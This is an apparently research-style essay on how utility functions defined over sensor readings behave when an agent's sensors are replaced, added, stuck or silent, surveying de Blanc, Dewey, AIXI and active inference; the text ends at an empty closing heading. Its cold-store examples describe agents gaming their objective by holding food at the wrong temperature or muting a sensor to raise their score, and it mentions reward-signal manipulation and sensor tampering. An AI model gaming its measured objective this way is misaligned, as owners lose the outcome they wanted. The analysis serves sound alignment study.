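# Utility functions defined over sensor inputs when an agent's perception changes

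## Background: observations, utility functions and three ways a sensor can change

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome that an agent might bring about, and an agent that follows one takes the action with the highest expected utility. An observation-based utility function scores only sequences of sensor readings, while a world-based utility function scores states of the world as the agent's model represents them.

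A designer can easily write a goal about sensor readings, because every reading the hardware can deliver can be listed in advance. But the designer usually wants some condition of the world that the readings track, not the readings themselves, and how well they track it depends on the sensor. People replace sensors, add new ones beside the old, and leave broken ones in place.

### Actions, observations and histories

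The usual formalism, presented compactly in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), divides time into steps. At each step the agent sends an action *a* from a finite set A and then receives an observation *o* from a finite set O. Each observation is a single symbol, and O, the observation alphabet, contains every symbol the sensors can deliver. The interaction history *h* = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) lists the actions and observations so far. The utility function *u* assigns every finite history a number between 0 and 1.

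To choose an action the agent also needs beliefs. Write ρ(*o* | *ha*) for the probability that it gives to observation *o* after history *h* and action *a*. Hibbard then defines the value *v* of a history by two equations that call on each other:

*v*(*h*) = *w* · *u*(*h*) + max over *a* of *v*(*ha*)

*v*(*ha*) = sum over *o* of ρ(*o* | *ha*) · *v*(*hao*)

Here *w* is a discount weight that depends on how far *h* extends past the present. The lower line averages over what the agent might observe after an action. The upper line adds the utility of the history reached to the value of acting as well as possible from there on. The agent takes the action with the highest *v*(*ha*). States of the world can enter this calculation through ρ, since the agent may well predict its observations by modelling their hidden causes, but they are never an argument of *u*.

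The standard agent in this literature is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Each of AIXI's observations comes with a reward, a number that arrives through the same channel, and AIXI papers call the pair a percept. AIXI considers every computer program *q* that would have produced the percepts so far in response to its actions, and gives each program the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count more. It then takes the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards up to some horizon. In Hibbard's notation, AIXI is the special case in which *u*(*h*) is the latest reward. No computer can run AIXI, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence.

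Rewards are not essential to the scheme. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, replaced AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function on the whole sequence of actions and perceptions, and pointed out that AIXI is the special case where this function adds up the rewards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) defines utility on infinite histories, and cites as an advantage that a goal can then refer to what the agent did as well as what it saw. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gave the general construction for any continuous utility function *u*, where continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference to the total. All three papers use a finite alphabet that stays the same for the agent's whole life. This is partly a mathematical convenience. Heinisch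 notes that a finite set of perceptions keeps expected utility finite even when *u* has no upper bound.

### Agents outside and inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the other background distinction with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He does not have to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, and her own decision is part of it.

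An agent like Alexei is non-embedded; other authors call such agents "dualistic", "Cartesian" or "decoupled". AIXI is a non-embedded agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe it as an agent that assumes it acts on the environment from outside and that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. An agent like Emmy is embedded. Demski and Garrabrant list four characteristics of embedded agents: they lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them.

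Emmy's lack of a clearly defined input channel matters most for this report. Alexei's observation is whatever appears on the screen. Emmy's has to travel through a probe, a cable, a converter and a memory cell, any of which someone, including Emmy, could unplug. It is not obvious which physical event along the way is "the observation".

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies an intermediate case, in which an agent's hypotheses describe "universes", each made up of the agent's own policy and its environment. Such an agent is embedded in one important respect, because it has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Its percepts still reach it as symbols in a sequence, much as they reach AIXI.

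### A sensor as a map

Roboticists have the most explicit account of what a sensor is. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (Tiwari, Sakcak and colleagues, 2022) treats a sensor as a function from the set of states X to a set of observations Y. The paper calls this function *h*, but this report calls it *s* because *h* already denotes a history. Typically, many states give the same observation. For example, a bumper switch sends 1 for every position in which it touches a wall and 0 for all others. The states that give a particular observation form its preimage, and the preimages divide X into separate classes. The sensor can tell two states apart only if they lie in different classes.

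Sensors can be compared by their classes. If every class of sensor *s*₁ fits inside some class of sensor *s*₂, then *s*₁ distinguishes every pair of states that *s*₂ distinguishes, and perhaps more. A function *g* can then compute the reading of *s*₂ from the reading of *s*₁, so that *s*₂(*x*) = *g*(*s*₁(*x*)) for every state *x*. Tiwari and colleagues say in this case that *s*₁ can simulate *s*₂. With noise, one state can produce several different symbols, so the classes overlap. *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (Zhang and Shell, 2021) handles this by letting a sensor be a collection of overlapping sets.

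The map also connects an observation-based utility function to the world. Suppose that *u* depends only on observations, and that the world passes through the states *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ. The agent's score is then *u*(*s*(*x*₁), …, *s*(*x*ₜ)). As a function of the states, this is a world-based utility function, which the designer determined by choosing *u* and installing *s*. A trial run in which the agent behaves well is therefore evidence about *u* and *s* together, not about *u* alone. If *s* changes, the agent's goal in the world changes too, even though no one has edited *u*.

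Most of the formal work holds the sensor map *s* constant. Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) state in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* that they fix the robot's sensors and actuators from the start. They do allow for disturbances, by giving the sensor map a second input *ψ* that can distort the reading.

Some goals about the world cannot be expressed in terms of sensor readings. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, work out when this happens. They treat a task as a set of complete runs, where a run lists every state, action and observation. One can state the task in terms of actions and observations only if no run inside the set has the same actions and observations as a run outside it. The task of repeatedly returning to a goal area passes this test if the robot has a detector that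 outputs 1 exactly when it is in the area. In their contrasting case, a robot with no sensor starts somewhere in a corridor of ten cells and must visit the leftmost one, cell 1. If it only moves right, it succeeds when it starts in cell 1 and fails when it starts in cell 2, but its record of actions is the same either way.

### The cold store

An invented example will keep the different cases comparable. An agent controls the cooling of a store that should stay between 2 and 4 °C. Its observation alphabet is the whole numbers from 0 to 99. A sensor in the middle of the store sends 1 when the temperature is in that range and 0 otherwise. The utility *u* is the share of readings equal to 1, so a day in which 22 of 24 hourly readings are 1 scores 22/24, or about 0.92. To keep the arithmetic simple, the temperature is always a whole number of degrees between 0 and 99.

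With this sensor, *u* equals the share of readings taken while the store was in the band, which is what the owner cares about. The other 98 symbols never occur, so nobody had any reason to ask how *u* treats them. In fact, *u* counts them as failures because they are not equal to 1.

Now a technician upgrades the sensor to a thermometer that reports whole degrees. The store is at 3 °C, so the reading is 3 and the score starts to fall. An agent that is still learning will try other settings and eventually find that the reading returns to 1 when the store is colder. It then holds the store at 1 °C, which is below the band, and earns a perfect score.

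The thermometer supplies all the information the old sensor did. If *g* turns the readings 2, 3 and 4 into 1 and all others into 0, *u* keeps its original meaning when applied to *g* of the readings. But *u* does not contain *g*, and the agent has no reason to add it. If temperatures need not be whole degrees, a thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree reads 2 at both 1.6 °C and 2.4 °C, though only 2.4 °C is in the band. No *g* can then recover the old sensor's output exactly, so an instrument with a hundred symbols may still be unable to replace one with two.

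In the case of addition, the owner keeps the original sensor and mounts a second in-band sensor by the door. Each observation is now a pair, with the reading from the middle of the store first and the reading from the door second. "Equal to 1" has no obvious meaning for a pair, so somebody has to choose a rule for scoring it. Three natural candidates are to use only the original sensor's reading, take the mean of the two readings, or take the minimum.

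| Reading (middle, door) | First only | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules agree whenever the two sensors agree. If the air in the store is well mixed, that could be nearly all the time, and a long record of operation would not show which rule the agent was using. The rules can rank plans differently when the agent has to trade one place against the other. Suppose a gentle cooling plan keeps the middle in the band for all ten readings but the door for only four, while a stronger plan keeps both places in the band for eight readings and neither for the other two. "First only" gives the gentle plan 1 and the strong plan 0.8, so it favours the gentle one. The mean gives them 0.7 and 0.8, and the minimum gives them 0.4 and 0.8, so both favour the strong one. If the gentle plan kept the door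 in the band for seven readings instead of four, its mean would rise to 0.85 and its minimum to 0.7, so the mean would now favour the gentle plan while the minimum would still favour the strong one. The old *u* does not determine which rule is right, because its author had only one sensor in mind.

The last change is loss. A sensor stuck at 1 sends the same symbol in every state, so its map has a single class that contains all of X. An agent that knows this expects the same future readings whatever it does. All its actions tie, and nothing in *u* favours running the compressor. The score creeps up towards 1 while the food spoils. A sensor stuck at 0 drags the score down instead, but for an agent that knows about the fault the actions tie just the same. An agent that does not know will behave differently in the two cases. Stuck at 1, it has every reason to carry on as before. Stuck at 0, it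 is likely to hunt through ever more extreme settings for one that works. (An agent might also have reasons to tamper with a sensor or to protect it, which the example leaves out.)

A stuck sensor is also harder to correct for by rewriting *u* than an upgraded one. With the thermometer, a better function of the readings was available. With a stuck sensor, two nights can have identical commands and readings even though the store was warm on one of them because a driver left the door open. By the criterion of Sakçak and colleagues, the owner's goal can no longer be posed in terms of actions and observations, so no rewriting of *u* in those terms can recover it.

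Finally, the sensor may send nothing. If ten time steps produce six readings of 1, one reading of 0 and three silences, the share of readings equal to 1 could be six out of seven, about 0.86, or six out of ten. The original definition doesn't settle which, because it assumed a reading at every step. Ignoring the silences gives six out of seven, but it would also let an agent that can mute its sensor raise its score by doing so when it expects a 0. Roboticists often reserve a symbol for missing readings. Tiwari and colleagues use "#" for "no value", and in *Belief Roadmaps with Uncertain Landmark Evanescence* (2025) the robot records a special symbol for each landmark that yields no measurement. Such a symbol makes the history complete again, but someone still has to decide how the utility function should value it.

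### Changed meaning and missing value

In these cases, *u* fails in one of two ways. With the thermometer and the stuck sensor, *u* still returns a number for every history, but that number no longer relates to the state of the store as it did before. With the pair of sensors and the silent sensor, *u* returns no number until someone extends it.

A missing value is usually easier to notice than a changed meaning, because a program that expects one symbol and gets two, or none, tends to stop with an error. A changed meaning can go on for months with excellent scores. Which failure occurs may depend on details that nobody considered part of the goal. Suppose an engineer avoids the error by packing the two in-band readings into one two-digit number. Then (1, 1) arrives as 11, (1, 0) as 10, and (0, 1) as 01, which is 1. These numbers are all in the old alphabet, so *u* has a value for each, but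 the agent now scores a success only when the door is in the band and the middle of the store is not. Similarly, when a sensor sends nothing, the result can be a stuck reading instead of a missing value if the input register keeps its last value until a new one arrives.

A non-embedded agent has one fixed alphabet. If *u* is defined on every finite history over that alphabet, its meaning can change, but it always assigns a value. A *u* defined only on infinite histories assigns no value to a history that ends. Wyeth and Hutter fix this by letting *u* assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones. The non-embedded model cannot represent the arrival of a second sensor with its own symbols. For an embedded agent, this is an ordinary event, because a sensor is another object that someone can bring in and connect.

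World-based utility functions can also become undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) concerns an agent whose goal refers to its ontology, the set of states and objects it uses to model the world. When the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, it must translate the goal before it can evaluate it. The paper mentions that defining utility entirely on percepts would avoid this problem, on the grounds that the set of possible percept sequences does not change. But that set does change when the cold store gains a second sensor. In the thermometer example, the set stays the same because the alphabet is 0 to 99 before and after, yet the agent still ends up holding the store at the wrong temperature.

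## Should a utility function depend on observations or on the world? The debate from 2009

A designer who expects to change the sensors might try to define the goal in terms of the cold store itself instead of the readings. *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (Peter de Blanc, 2009) presents and rejects an argument that no agent could have such a goal, and readers responded at length in the comments.

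He calls an observation-based utility function "perception-determined", meaning that it depends only on the signals a mind receives from the world. Pleasure minus pain is an example, but the number of living humans is not.

The argument starts from the fact that once we know the complete state of an agent's mind, learning more about the outside world doesn't help us predict its decision. In probability terms, the mind "screens off" the world from the decision. Defenders of this view conclude that the input to a utility function has to be a state of mind, and that an agent choosing between outcomes can only compare the experiences it expects to have. If someone says she would die to save others, they answer that she must expect a few moments of satisfaction great enough to outweigh the rest of her life.

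De Blanc doubts that it is psychologically possible to feel a lifetime's worth of satisfaction in a few moments, but he objects mainly to the logic.

### Where the calculation happens and what it is about

To compare plans by expected utility, an agent has to predict possible futures and score them. The screening-off argument is correct that all this happens in the agent's mind now. But each predicted future contains many things besides the agent's own later experiences, and the agent can score any of them. De Blanc's examples are how many people there are and how many of them have ice cream cones. He thinks the mistake is to confuse the mind doing the calculating with the predicted minds inside those futures.

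The standard theorem about expected utility allows a utility function to depend on the world and not only on observations. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), the agent behaves as though it maximised the expectation of some function on the outcomes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for any finite set of outcomes. His example of an outcome is a whole trajectory, which lists the hidden states of the world along with the observations and actions.

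The stuck sensor in the cold store shows the practical difference. Suppose the agent knows that its sensor will send 1 whatever happens. Its model predicts that the store will be in the temperature band for 80% of the day with the compressor running and 10% without. A utility function over readings gives both plans 1, so they tie. One over predicted temperature gives them 0.8 and 0.1, so the agent has a reason to act on what it knows and runs the compressor. No later reading will confirm that this was right, and the agent still cannot react to a door that a driver left open, because it will never find out.

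JGWeissman (2010) pointed out in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* that having a utility function about the world is not quite enough. Suppose an agent has a routine that estimates how good the state of the world is, given what the agent currently knows. To illustrate with made-up numbers, option A would produce a world worth 2 but leave the agent falsely believing it was worth 9, while option B would produce a world worth 5. The agent's choice depends on how it uses the routine when planning. If it picks the action after which it expects the routine to return the highest number, it picks A. If it applies the routine now to the predicted result of each action, it picks B.

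### The two pills

A commenter on de Blanc's post used a thought experiment to argue that people care about more than their own experiences. Your best friend is dying, and you can have only one of two pills. If he swallows pill A, he will recover, but he will give off a pheromone that convinces you for the rest of your life that he died, and you will never meet again. If you swallow pill B, he will die, but you will believe that he recovered and moved to another planet, and you will occasionally hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him. Pill B gives you much better experiences, but the commenter presumes that you would choose pill A.

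A defender of perception-determined utility can say that choosing pill A feels better at the moment of choice. Another commenter made the same argument about self-sacrifice, saying that it pleases you now to think of yourself as someone who would do it. But that pleasure depends on what you predict will happen to your friend, so a predicted state of the world still determines the choice. Someone else replied that a hallucination indistinguishable from the real friend would be as much a person as he was. If the conversations are removed from the story and only the false belief remains, pill A still seems the better choice.

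The case is evidence about people. Neither it nor de Blanc's argument shows that a machine must have goals about the world. As one of his critics noted, an agent could coherently care only about the number of paperclips it perceives in its field of vision. De Blanc shows that a designer can define utility over either observations or the world, so she has to choose on other grounds, such as what happens when the sensors change.

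### "Only inputs are available"

One commenter in the thread replied that an adult agent has only its perceptions and internal state to go on, and that its access to that state can be treated as another set of sensors. Apart from what it inherited, everything the agent knows came in as sense data, so it would have to reconstruct the world from that data before it could apply a function about the world. The world-based functions that an agent can compute are therefore a subset of the observation-based ones.

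Written out, the claim is correct. Let *W* be a utility function on sequences of world states, and let *x* stand for a whole sequence. After the history *h*, the agent cannot simply look up *W*(*x*), because it does not know *x*. It can compute the expected value:

*u*(*h*) = sum over *x* of P(*x* | *h*) · *W*(*x*)

Once the agent's beliefs are fixed, the right-hand side depends only on *h*, so *u* is an observation-based utility function. An agent that maximises the expected value of *u* makes the same choices as an agent with the same beliefs that maximises the expected value of *W*, because averaging over the possible states given each history, and then over histories, gives the same result as averaging over states directly.

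The problem lies in calculating P(*x* | *h*). The agent starts with the probability of each state sequence given its actions, uses the sensor map *s* to rule out sequences that would have produced readings other than those in *h*, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The commenter's exception for what the agent inherited matters because the rule for inferring states from readings is not itself a reading, and the agent needs such a rule before it can interpret its first observation.

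A designer can therefore build the agent in two ways. She can work out *u* once, using today's sensor map, and store the result as a fixed function of raw readings. Or she can store *W* and have the agent recompute P(*x* | *h*) from its current beliefs about the sensor. Until someone changes the sensor, nobody could tell the two agents apart. After the technician replaces the in-band sensor with the thermometer, they value the same readings differently:

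| Reading | Value using the old sensor map | Value using the thermometer's map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | none | 1 |
| 5 to 99 | none | 0 |

"None" means that the old sensor never sends the symbol, so the striking out leaves no state sequences to average over. The original *u* happened to assign 0 in these cases.

A defender of the reply can answer that the designer stored the wrong function. A fixed function of the whole history could allow for sensor changes from the start by giving some probability to each way the sensor might change. The old sensor cannot send a 3, so once a 3 appears in the history, the function would treat later 1s as 1 °C. This works, so the subset claim survives in principle. But the designer has to foresee the replacement well enough to give it some probability, and the alphabet must already contain the new sensor's symbols. If the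 owner adds a sensor by the door and the observations become pairs, a function defined on the old histories is undefined on the new ones. Some changes also cannot be detected from any single reading. If the new sensor uses the same two symbols with their meanings swapped, the agent will have to notice that cooling no longer affects the readings in the usual way.

A later forum post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, takes observations out of the utility function altogether. Its target is Heinisch's agent, whose utility function on whole histories, the post objects, "still only takes what the agent can see". In the AIXI setting, the program *q* that the world runs on and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. So the post defines *U* on programs and actions, and the agent follows the policy that maximises

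sum over *q* of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) · *U*(*q*, *a*₁ … *a*ₘ)

where *q* ranges over the programs that fit the history so far, and *a*₁ … *a*ₘ are the actions that the policy would take in *q*. Observations now serve only to rule out programs. If the technician swaps the sensor, the swap is an event inside *q*, and *U* can go on scoring the temperature.

The difficulty then lies in defining *U*, which has to identify the cold store inside an arbitrary program and determine how warm it is. Hibbard's model-based utility functions keep the history as the formal argument but compute utility using a model that the agent infers. In 2011, de Blanc himself proposed a method for transferring a goal from one model to another.

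### Dewey's observation-utility maximizers

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, came to observation-based functions from a different worry. He argued that a reinforcement learner in the real world has the goal of maximising the rewards it expects, which is not what its makers want. One alternative that he examined is the observation-utility maximizer, or O-maximizer. After the history so far, *h*ₖ₋₁, it takes the action *a* that maximises

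sum over *h* of P(*h* | *h*ₖ₋₁*a*) · *U*(*h*)

Here *h* ranges over complete histories up to a final step *m*, P is the agent's prediction, and *U* is a utility function on histories. The agent calculates *U* internally, unlike a reward. It applies its present *U* to the histories it predicts, much as JGWeissman recommended, so it has no general reason to bring about a future in which an altered utility function would return higher numbers.

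Dewey's draft of the paper includes a short proof that this form covers every agent whose actions depend on its history. Let *A*(*h*) be the action such an agent takes after history *h*. Define *U* to be 1 for a history in which every action is the one the agent would have taken at that point, and 0 for all others. To maximize this *U*, an O-maximizer must act exactly as the original agent does. A commenter on de Blanc's post gave the same construction, and warned that the objects such a function assigns utility to may be "ridiculously complicated".

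The proof is sound, but it doesn't help with changing sensors. For any finished agent, it constructs a *U* on which that agent gets a perfect score. The agent that ended up holding the store at 1 °C after the thermometer arrived is therefore an O-maximizer, but so are an agent that keeps the store at 3 °C and one that turns the compressor off every Tuesday, each with a different *U*. The designer, however, starts with a goal, cold food, and needs a *U* that will still represent it after the technician's visit. And if nobody has settled what *A* does on receiving a pair of readings, the constructed *U* has no value for histories that contain pairs.

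Some readers objected that this *U* plays no part in choosing the action, because evaluating *U* requires running *A*, which already produces the action. Dewey concluded only that, since O-maximizers include all agents, one cannot show that they share a characteristic pattern of behaviour, as he thought one could for reward maximizers.

His own solution was the value learner, an agent that starts without knowing its utility function and learns it from evidence. The designer still has to specify what counts as evidence. That evidence reaches the agent through its sensors, so a changed sensor map could mislead a value learner about its goal as well as about the world.

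A commenter on de Blanc's post was puzzled that Dewey had defined utility over observations, since de Blanc had advised him. The reply was that a utility function determined by perceptions does not describe human values well, and that Dewey had at one point talked about a "hidden reward tape", which seems not to have made it into the paper. The name suggests a reward that the agent never observes.

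### Goals as preferred distributions

Designers still define goals on observations. This is common in active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which the goal is a probability distribution and the agent acts to make its observations match that distribution. *A conversion between utility and information*, which appeared in 2009, the same year as de Blanc's post, presents a related idea. It links the probability of a history to its desirability, on the intuition that an agent should act to make the histories it desires more probable.

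Levine gives the current formulation, in which the designer chooses a distribution *g* over observations. The agent scores a policy at each time step by taking the expected value of −log *g*(*o*) and subtracting the information it expects the observation to carry about the hidden state of the world. It picks a policy with a low total score. The quantity −log *g*(*o*) measures how surprising *o* would be if *g* were a prediction. In Levine's example, a creature whose *g* puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37 °C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

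Leaving the information term aside, minimising this cost is the same as maximising the expected value of

*u* = sum over *t* of log *g*(*o*ₜ)

which is an observation-based utility function that adds up over time. One can also go in the other direction. Given any bounded utility *v* on single observations from a finite alphabet, set *g*(*o*) = e^(*v*(*o*)) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^(*v*(*o*)) over the whole alphabet. Then log *g*(*o*) = *v*(*o*) − log Z. Since log Z is the same for every observation, the preferences are unchanged.

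This makes the addition of a sensor easy to work through. Suppose the owner of the cold store sets *g*(1) = 0.9 and *g*(0) = 0.1 for the sensor in the middle. With natural logarithms, a reading of 1 contributes −0.105 and a reading of 0 contributes −2.303. She then mounts the second sensor by the door. Having no view about its readings, she gives each of its two symbols probability ½, whatever the middle sensor reads. Every pair now scores log 2, or 0.693, less than the middle reading did alone. The gentle and strong cooling plans compared earlier keep the middle in the band for ten and eight readings out of ten, so they score:

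| Plan | Middle sensor alone | Both sensors, uniform preference for the door |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | −1.05 | −7.99 |
| Strong | −5.45 | −12.38 |

The gentle plan leads by about 4.4 in both columns. In general, a uniform preference over K new symbols subtracts log K at every step, whatever the agent does, so the agent gives the new readings no value of their own and ranks plans just as the "first only" rule does. A uniform distribution is therefore the wrong rule for an owner who cares about the food by the door, even though it may look like a way of not deciding.

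The constant cancels only if the new reading arrives at every step under every plan. If the agent can mute the door sensor and the score leaves out missing readings, the agent gains 0.693 for each missing reading. If the extra sensor were a thermometer with a hundred symbols, the gain would be log 100, or 4.605, more than twice the 2.197 difference between a good reading and a bad one in the middle of the store. The owner can remove this incentive by adding a "no reading" symbol to the distribution, with the same probability as the others.

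For a full active inference agent, the information term also matters. A two-symbol sensor can carry at most 0.693 nats of information per step. That alone is enough to make the agent accept a rise of about 0.32 in the probability of a bad reading from the middle of the store. So the door sensor can change what the agent does even though the agent is indifferent between the sensor's readings.

Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference*, deliberately include observations that have no value to the agent. In one of their simulations, an agent moves a 1 kg load between ten positions on an aluminium beam and tries to bend the beam as much as possible. The supports switch at random among three configurations that the agent cannot see. From three noisy sensors, it gets a category for the pattern of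 the signals and a level for their overall size. The agent has preferences only about the level. It uses the category to help infer which supports are in place, and so where to put the load.

Torzoni and colleagues also normalise the level separately for each category, so the agent judges a signal by what is normal in that context. The same level can therefore stand for different amounts of bending. The categories come from clustering data from an initial exploratory phase, so a different clustering could change which amounts of bending satisfy the same preference.

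An agent that starts out neutral about a sensor reading can develop a preference about it. In *Active inference* (2019), an agent starts with flat preferences and learns them from experience by updating a count for each possible outcome. Suppose the cold store's agent did this for the door sensor, starting each symbol's count at 1 and adding 1 whenever that symbol arrived. After eight readings of 0 and two of 1, the counts would be 9 and 3, and the agent would prefer 0 with weight 0.75. It would now prefer the door area to be out of the band because it usually had been. *Active inference* notes that its agents could come to seek Frisbees or holes, depending on their experience.

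In active inference, an agent's goals can be defined as a preferred distribution over either observations or states. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) explain this in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* and note that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify that distribution. In their grid-world experiment, they put the preferences on states, which the agent observes directly. Where the state is hidden, a preference over states would not need extending when someone adds a sensor, because the new readings would only change the agent's beliefs about the state. But the designer has to know what the states mean. In the beam simulation, the hidden states that represent the supports begin as empty slots and acquire a meaning only as the agent learns, so an engineer cannot specify preferences over them in advance, as she can for signal levels.

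## Translating a goal between world models, and the fixed sensors this assumed, 2011

A goal defined over hidden states can also fail, because the agent may stop using those states. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which appeared two years after his forum post, de Blanc considers an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so the definition no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent cannot plan until its goal is defined over the new states. People can have such crises too. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* page gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to work out again what to care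 about.

De Blanc's paper mentions that defining a goal entirely on percepts would avoid the problem, but he does not favour this approach. A reward signal is only a proxy for what designers want, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces it.

De Blanc's claim that the set of percept sequences does not change assumes that the alphabets of sensor and motor symbols are "fixed properties of our agent's embodiment", an assumption he states only in his mathematical setup. His method for translating goals about the world relies on the same assumption, because the method uses the shared symbols to match the old model to the new one.

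### Matching two models

The method applies to finite state models. At each step, such a model takes in a motor symbol *x* (the agent's action), moves to a hidden state, and outputs a sensor symbol (the agent's observation). A model with *n* states has one *n* × *n* transition matrix *T*ˣ for each motor symbol. Column *j* of *T*ˣ lists the probability of each next state if the agent does *x* in state *j*. The model's output matrix *A* is a sensor map that allows for noise. Column *j* of *A* lists the probability of each sensor symbol in state *j*. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

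To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a matrix φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If the row *U* lists the utilities of the old states, then *U*φ lists the utilities of the new ones, and each new state gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' labels. If the models are nearly isomorphic (nearly identical apart from labels), φ should nearly be an isomorphism. Since isomorphisms can be inverted, he also looks for a matrix in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse.

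He borrows the test of a good pair of maps from computer science, where two systems bisimulate each other if each can stand in for the other. To predict what action *x* does in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back. φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should therefore be close to *T*₁ˣ and, in the other direction, φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to *T*₀ˣ. The models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will sense, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁φ⁻¹ to *A*₀.

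De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = sum over all entries of *P*ᵢⱼ · log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *Q*ᵢⱼ)

The best pair of maps minimises the total

sum over *x* of [ D(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + D(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + D(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

The last two terms follow de Blanc's verbal description. His printed formula has φ⁻¹*A*₀φ and φ*A*₁φ⁻¹ instead, which must be a mistake, because the matrices in his own example have the wrong dimensions to be multiplied that way.

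In the May 2011 LessWrong thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this divergence, which gives a different answer if you swap *P* and *Q*. The asymmetry is less of a problem than the reader feared, because *P* is always a model's own prediction and *Q* the translated one, and the total treats the old and new models alike. With these roles, the penalty is infinite when a translation rules out something that is possible under the model, and finite when the translation is only vague. De Blanc doesn't explain why he preferred this measure to others. Another reader thought that looking for specific algorithms was "highly premature" when choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies.

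### Four cells become five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor has three symbols, for the left end, the right end and neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so *U* = (0, 0, 0, 1). It then discovers the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc searched for the two maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search found several local optima. The best φ from ten runs was:

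| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new middle cell counts as roughly half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. Multiplying by *U* picks out the bottom row, so the new utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as expected.

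The sensor terms help produce this answer. If φ sent new cell 4 entirely to the old right end, the translated model would assign probability 1 to "right end" in a cell where the agent sees "neither", and the penalty would be infinite.

De Blanc's observation that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state holds at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. An agent in new cell 3 that translates its position into the old model and back gives cell 3 a probability of only 0.276. (One entry in the matrix for the opposite round trip, 0.137, is evidently a misprint for 0.001, since its column would otherwise add up to more than 1.) Predictions from the middle are also inaccurate. If the agent moves right from cell 3, the translated model gives a probability of 0.36 to cell 4, where the agent will be, and 0.50 to cell 5.

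The criterion doesn't single out this φ either. If the published maps are adjusted so that φ splits new cell 3 exactly in half and φ⁻¹ is symmetric, the total penalty is 6.79. This φ⁻¹ sends old cell 2 to new cells 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.71 and 0.29, and old cell 3 to new cells 4 and 3 with the same probabilities. A second pair of maps has the same total penalty. Its φ splits new cell 4 instead, half to old cell 3 and half to the old right end, and sends new cell 3 to old cell 3. Its φ⁻¹ sends old cell 3 to new cells 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.71 and 0.29, and the old right end to new cells 5 and 4 with the same probabilities. The second pair predicts movements better and sensor readings worse, and the two effects cancel.

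The second translation gives utilities of (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1). The 0.5 goes to the cell one step short of the right end, which De Blanc had mentioned as an answer that stretches plausibility. The right end is still the best place to stand, so the difference hardly matters for his goal. It matters more for a goal that gives each cell a different value. If the old cells were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 under the tidied map, and 0, 1, 2, 2.5 and 3 under the second translation. Offered a choice between cell 3 and an even chance of either end, an agent using the tidied map would be indifferent, while one using the second translation would take cell 3.

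### New sensors

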